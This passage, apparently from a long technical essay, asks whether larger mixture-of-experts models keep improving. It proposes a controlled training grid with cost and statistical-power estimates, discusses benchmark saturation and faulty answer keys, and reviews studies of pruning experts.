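Such plans are weak evidence about whether size works. These companies have run experiments that outsiders can't see, and they would hardly spend so much if none had shown a benefit. But they may also want a large model mainly to teach smaller ones, or to avoid falling behind a competitor. Investors pay attention to size as well. Shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) had fallen 21.9% by midday after Moonshot AI unveiled K3, according to AskFuzz's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). This gives Moonshot a commercial reason to build large models and Z.ai a reason to play them down. Z.ai's decision to make its next model much larger deserves slightly more weight, because the company is spending its own money in a way that contradicts the headline version of its founder's argument.

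## How the claim could be tested

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of size. A decisive experiment would be to train a grid of MoE models from scratch, varying total parameters, active parameters, depth and training text separately, and then give every model the same post-training. Nobody has published such an experiment, but a small version would be affordable.

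### A grid of models

One possible grid uses these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8, 16, 32 and 64 billion |
| Active parameters | 1 and 2 billion |
| Layers | 24 and 48 |
| Training tokens | 320 billion and 1.28 trillion |
| Post-training | none, short, medium and long |

The first four rows give 32 base models, and the last row turns them into 128 models to test. Researchers would change total parameters alone by adding experts while keeping the number of experts the router picks the same. They would change depth at a fixed size by doubling the number of layers and making each one narrower, so this part of the grid would compare deeper, narrower models with shallower, wider ones.

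Training on two amounts of text would show whether size or a shortage of text caused the decline in Nakamura and colleagues' arithmetic scores, which began below about 20 tokens per total parameter. This grid reaches that ratio at 16 billion parameters with the smaller amount of text and at 64 billion with the larger. If a shortage of text is the cause, the peak in scores should move from 16 billion to 64 billion when the models get more text. If size is the cause, it should stay at 16 billion.

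Every model would take two sets of tests, one of factual recall and one of reasoning problems that supply all the necessary facts. The four readings of Tang's claim predict different results:

| Reading | Recall as total parameters grow | Reasoning as total parameters grow |
|---|---|---|
| Size stops helping altogether | Levels off | Levels off |
| Size adds only knowledge | Keeps rising | Levels off |
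| Post-training is a better use of the budget | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, but by less than the same money would buy in post-training |
| Ceilings are local | Levels off for some sets of facts | Levels off at sizes that depend on the task and the training recipe |

A test of the budget reading must measure costs in money as well as FLOPs, because idle experts add almost no arithmetic but take up memory both during training and whenever the model answers a user.

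### Why the effect of size may depend on post-training

Suppose a 16-billion-parameter model solves 20% of a set of reasoning problems before post-training and a 64-billion-parameter model solves 30%. Long post-training then raises the smaller model to 60%. If the larger model also reaches 60%, post-training has made up for the difference in size. If it reaches 70%, the gains from size and post-training add up, and if it reaches 80%, size matters more after post-training than it did before.

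The smaller model's scores are the same in all three cases, so the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 can't show which is true. The most important quantity to measure is the change in the gap, which statisticians call an interaction. A developer can safely put off building a larger model if post-training closes the gap, but not if post-training widens it, as Moonshot AI's argument for K3 implies.

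Researchers would have to choose in advance how to measure the gap between the larger and smaller models. If post-training removes the same share of errors at both sizes, the gap in percentage points shrinks. Comparing the share of errors removed would keep researchers from mistaking that smaller gap for evidence that size matters less.

The test needs several post-training budgets, since a larger model may lead at one budget only because it learns faster. Scores eventually levelled off in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, so longer runs would show whether the larger model also levels off at a higher score. Using MoE models makes the comparison fairer, because models with the same number of active parameters need about the same compute per token. Researchers can therefore give them equal numbers of attempts and nearly equal compute. Tan and colleagues used dense models and could hold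 only one of these equal at a time, and the winning model depended on which one they chose.

### Existing runs and the cost of new ones

Nakamura and colleagues have covered part of such a grid, and their 16-layer models and a smaller set of 32-layer models showed the same dependence on tokens per parameter. They have released the trained models, so another team could start by post-training them for much longer. McLeish and colleagues have released more than 4,000 checkpoints from models of different widths and depths, but these models are dense, so they can't be used to separate the effects of total and active parameters. The parts of the grid that use more training text and the long post-training runs would be new.

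Pretraining the 32 base models would take about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, with N as active parameters. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that would take about 160,000 chip-hours and cost $320,000. Post-training each model on 26 billion tokens of its own attempts, at a tenth of that efficiency, would add about 70,000 chip-hours and $140,000. Saving each model partway through training would provide the shorter budgets. Tuning the settings and repeating some runs could triple the total to nearly $1.5 million.

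A small grid might miss a threshold at a trillion parameters. A grid of models with 250 billion to 2 trillion total parameters, 20 or 40 billion active parameters, and 40 or 80 layers, trained on 10 or 40 trillion tokens, would take about 100 million chip-hours, or $200 million before post-training. The cheapest useful part is four models that differ only in total size, each with 40 billion active parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, for about $53 million. All of these models would have to be trained from scratch, because released models of those sizes were trained on different text. The true cost would be higher, since the largest models need more chips to hold them and more communication between chips.

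### How hard a plateau is to detect

Even a perfectly controlled experiment can miss a real gain. Suppose the percentage of questions that a model with N total parameters gets wrong is

error = 20 + 20 × (N / 250 billion)^−0.5

This gives an error of 40% at 250 billion parameters, 34.1% at 500 billion, 30% at 1 trillion and 27.1% at 2 trillion. With a threshold at 1 trillion, the error would still be 30% at 2 trillion. The two theories give the same errors up to 1 trillion and differ by only 2.9 points at 2 trillion.

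The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the number each must answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. Putting in 0.300 and 0.271 gives 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.0293², or about 3,700 questions. With 500 questions, a researcher would miss the real gain more than four times out of five. Failing to find a significant difference on a test that small is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

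Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because models tend to get the same ones wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference question by question. This subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the sum in square brackets, where ρ is the correlation between the models' results. With a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls to about 1,900 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many tests, this method typically cuts the number by about half. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, which would lower the requirement to about 1,700.

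Collecting several answers to each question also helps, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. On the mathematics test MATH-500, Wang found that this inconsistency typically made up at least four fifths of the variance in the difference between two models. If that held here, averaging ten answers per question would cut the number of questions needed to about 500. Each model would have to write 5,000 answers instead of 1,900, so this is worthwhile mainly when good questions are scarcer than computing time.

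An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it compares four scores instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 2.9 points would take twice as many questions as detecting a simple difference of that size. An interaction half as large would take eight times as many, or about 15,000 with pairing. Fitting one formula to all the models in the grid would reduce the number of questions needed, since every model would contribute to the estimate.

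More questions don't always solve the problem. Kotawala examined the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The test couldn't reliably separate four of the pairs, or six after he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Extra questions also can't remove chance differences between training runs, so researchers would have to train some models more than once.

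### False plateaus

Scores can also level off while ability is still improving, most simply because a test has become too easy. GLM-5 and its smaller predecessor both scored about 93% on AIME, so that test couldn't have shown much benefit from size. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when its scores can no longer separate the leading models and those models are near the highest score the test seems to allow. It found that nearly half of 60 widely used tests were saturated, and that older tests were more likely to be. The exact share depends on the paper's method, which gives a test of 10,000 questions the statistical weight of only 100.

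Errors in a benchmark's answer key or tests can keep the highest possible score well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, for example because the fix didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might score only 84%.

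OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. Leading models had still reached 80.3% on it. Some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

A large model can also look worse because researchers chose its training settings for a smaller one. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one until they raised the weight decay. The learning rate can also change estimates of the best model size. When McLeish and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens at the normal learning rate, the best size grew as the 0.50 power of compute. When they halved the rate, the exponent rose to 0.60. With ten times the compute,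 a developer would make the model 3.2 times larger by the first estimate and 4.0 times larger by the second.

Too little text can also produce a false plateau, and the peak in Nakamura and colleagues' arithmetic scores may be an example.

The way long tasks are scored can make an improvement look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a task has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of such tasks, and one that gets 99.5% right completes 90%. A researcher who measured single steps would see a gain of half a percentage point and might conclude that progress had stopped. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument against judging models by short tasks. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its accuracy per step, so the same gain doubles that number from 69 to 138.

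All-or-nothing scoring hides progress when accuracy per step is low. Raising that accuracy from 70% to 80% raises success on twenty-step tasks from 0.08% to 1.2%, but on a 100-task test both models would probably score close to zero. The test could therefore miss a large improvement in a larger model's accuracy per step, so researchers should record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that accuracy changes during long tasks, and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

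### Cheaper tests on reasoning and depth

Anyone with access to open models could start with questions that supply all the facts. For Tang's example of the software flaw, the prompt would include every function and explain how a negative length can turn into a huge positive one. The model would only have to follow the value through the code. Researchers could vary the number of steps from two to twenty and leave the explanation out of half the attempts. The difference in results between the two versions would show how much stored knowledge helps.

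If models with more experts still did better when every model had the explanation, size would be doing more than supplying missing facts. Released models also differ in post-training, so the cleanest comparison would use models from a single experiment, such as those of Nakamura and colleagues.

Researchers could test depth without changing total parameters by training models that run the same layers one, two or four times. If Tang is right, the extra passes should improve reasoning and hardly change recall. Looping also adds computation, so the experiment needs a comparison model that runs its layers once but uses more experts per token, with the same total parameters and compute as the looped model. If the looped model reasons better, the improvement comes from depth and not just from the added computation.

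### Removing experts from a trained model

Researchers can also remove experts from a trained mixture-of-experts model and see which abilities it loses first. This reduces total parameters but not active parameters, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token. If idle parameters mostly store facts, recall should get worse before reasoning does.

In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed up to half the experts from models with 21 billion to 1 trillion parameters, without further training. Their method, REAP, runs sample text through the model and records the size of each expert's output, multiplied by the weight the router gives it. It averages this over the tokens that use the expert, then removes the experts with the lowest averages. The table shows scores before and after they removed half the experts. Dashes mark scores they didn't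 report.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 88.7 → 85.7 | 55.8 → 54.1 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 88.2 → 85.7 | 58.0 → 51.5 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | – | 63.6 → 61.9 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | – | 63.1 → 62.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Kimi K2 wrote code almost as well after losing about half a trillion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks that size adds only knowledge, because the result depended heavily on the sample text used to choose which experts to keep. Lasby and colleagues used mathematical text to choose them for the mathematics tests, and programming examples for the code and multiple-choice tests. When they used general web text instead, accuracy on code collapsed, in some cases to zero, while multiple-choice scores improved slightly. Kimi K2's score on tool use over several turns also fell from 35.5%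 to 16.4%, so it didn't keep all its practical abilities.

The rule for removing experts can reverse the order in which abilities fail. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for removing a quarter of the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One keeps the experts to which the router gives the most probability. Another, called MESA, repeatedly protects whichever of six subjects is losing the most. Scores are percentages.

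| Rule | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 64.5 | 84.0 |
| REAP | 73.3 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| Router probability | 46.7 | 56.9 | 80.3 |
| MESA | 63.3 | 65.5 | 79.5 |

When experts are removed using REAP, the model keeps most of its ability in mathematics but does worse in science, whereas using router probability hurts mathematics far more than the other two subjects. Removing experts at random cut the AIME score to 33.3%, so mathematics depends on experts that a poor rule can remove. Random removal also improved the model's predictions of ordinary text, which is another reason not to rely on loss. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues didn't find the same trade-off in Mixtral, an older model whose router distinguishes more sharply between experts.

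Results from other studies differ on which abilities decline most when experts are removed. *SHAPE* (2026) removed up to 40% of experts and found that arithmetic, programming and difficult science questions suffered more than MedMCQA's medical exam questions. *Fine-Grained Units, Flat Decisions* (2026) compared eight methods that each removed a quarter of the expert parameters from a Qwen3 model. Scores on HumanEval's programming tasks fell from 96% to between 0% and 94%, depending on the method. GPQA scores fell by at least 13 points with every method, but GPQA questions need both specialist knowledge and reasoning.

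The abilities may not divide neatly between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removed individual neurons, the small units inside each expert. They found that neurons important for one subject tended to cluster in certain experts, but those experts also served other subjects. When they used sample text from eleven areas to choose which half of a Qwen3 model's neurons to remove, the model solved less than 1% of HumanEval tasks. When they used only the five areas that required written answers, it solved 63% with the same number of parameters.

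Zhou and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and written tasks on the same subject relied on partly different neurons. The large drop in multiple-choice scores that Lasby and colleagues found may therefore reflect the question format as well as lost knowledge.

Reasoning can also break down suddenly. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) cut a 122-billion-parameter model from 256 experts per layer to 64. On programming problems, the reduced model began to repeat itself word for word until it reached the token limit. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) produced similar repetition in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1 by removing just a few unusually important experts. Damage to reasoning therefore depends heavily on which parameters a model loses, as well as how many.

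A removal experiment also can't show what a smaller model would have learned if trained without those experts from the start. A fairer version would remove experts at random several times, retrain each smaller model on the same mixed text, and test recall and reasoning in the same format. If recall stayed low after retraining while reasoning recovered fully, that would be good evidence that the missing parameters had mainly stored facts.
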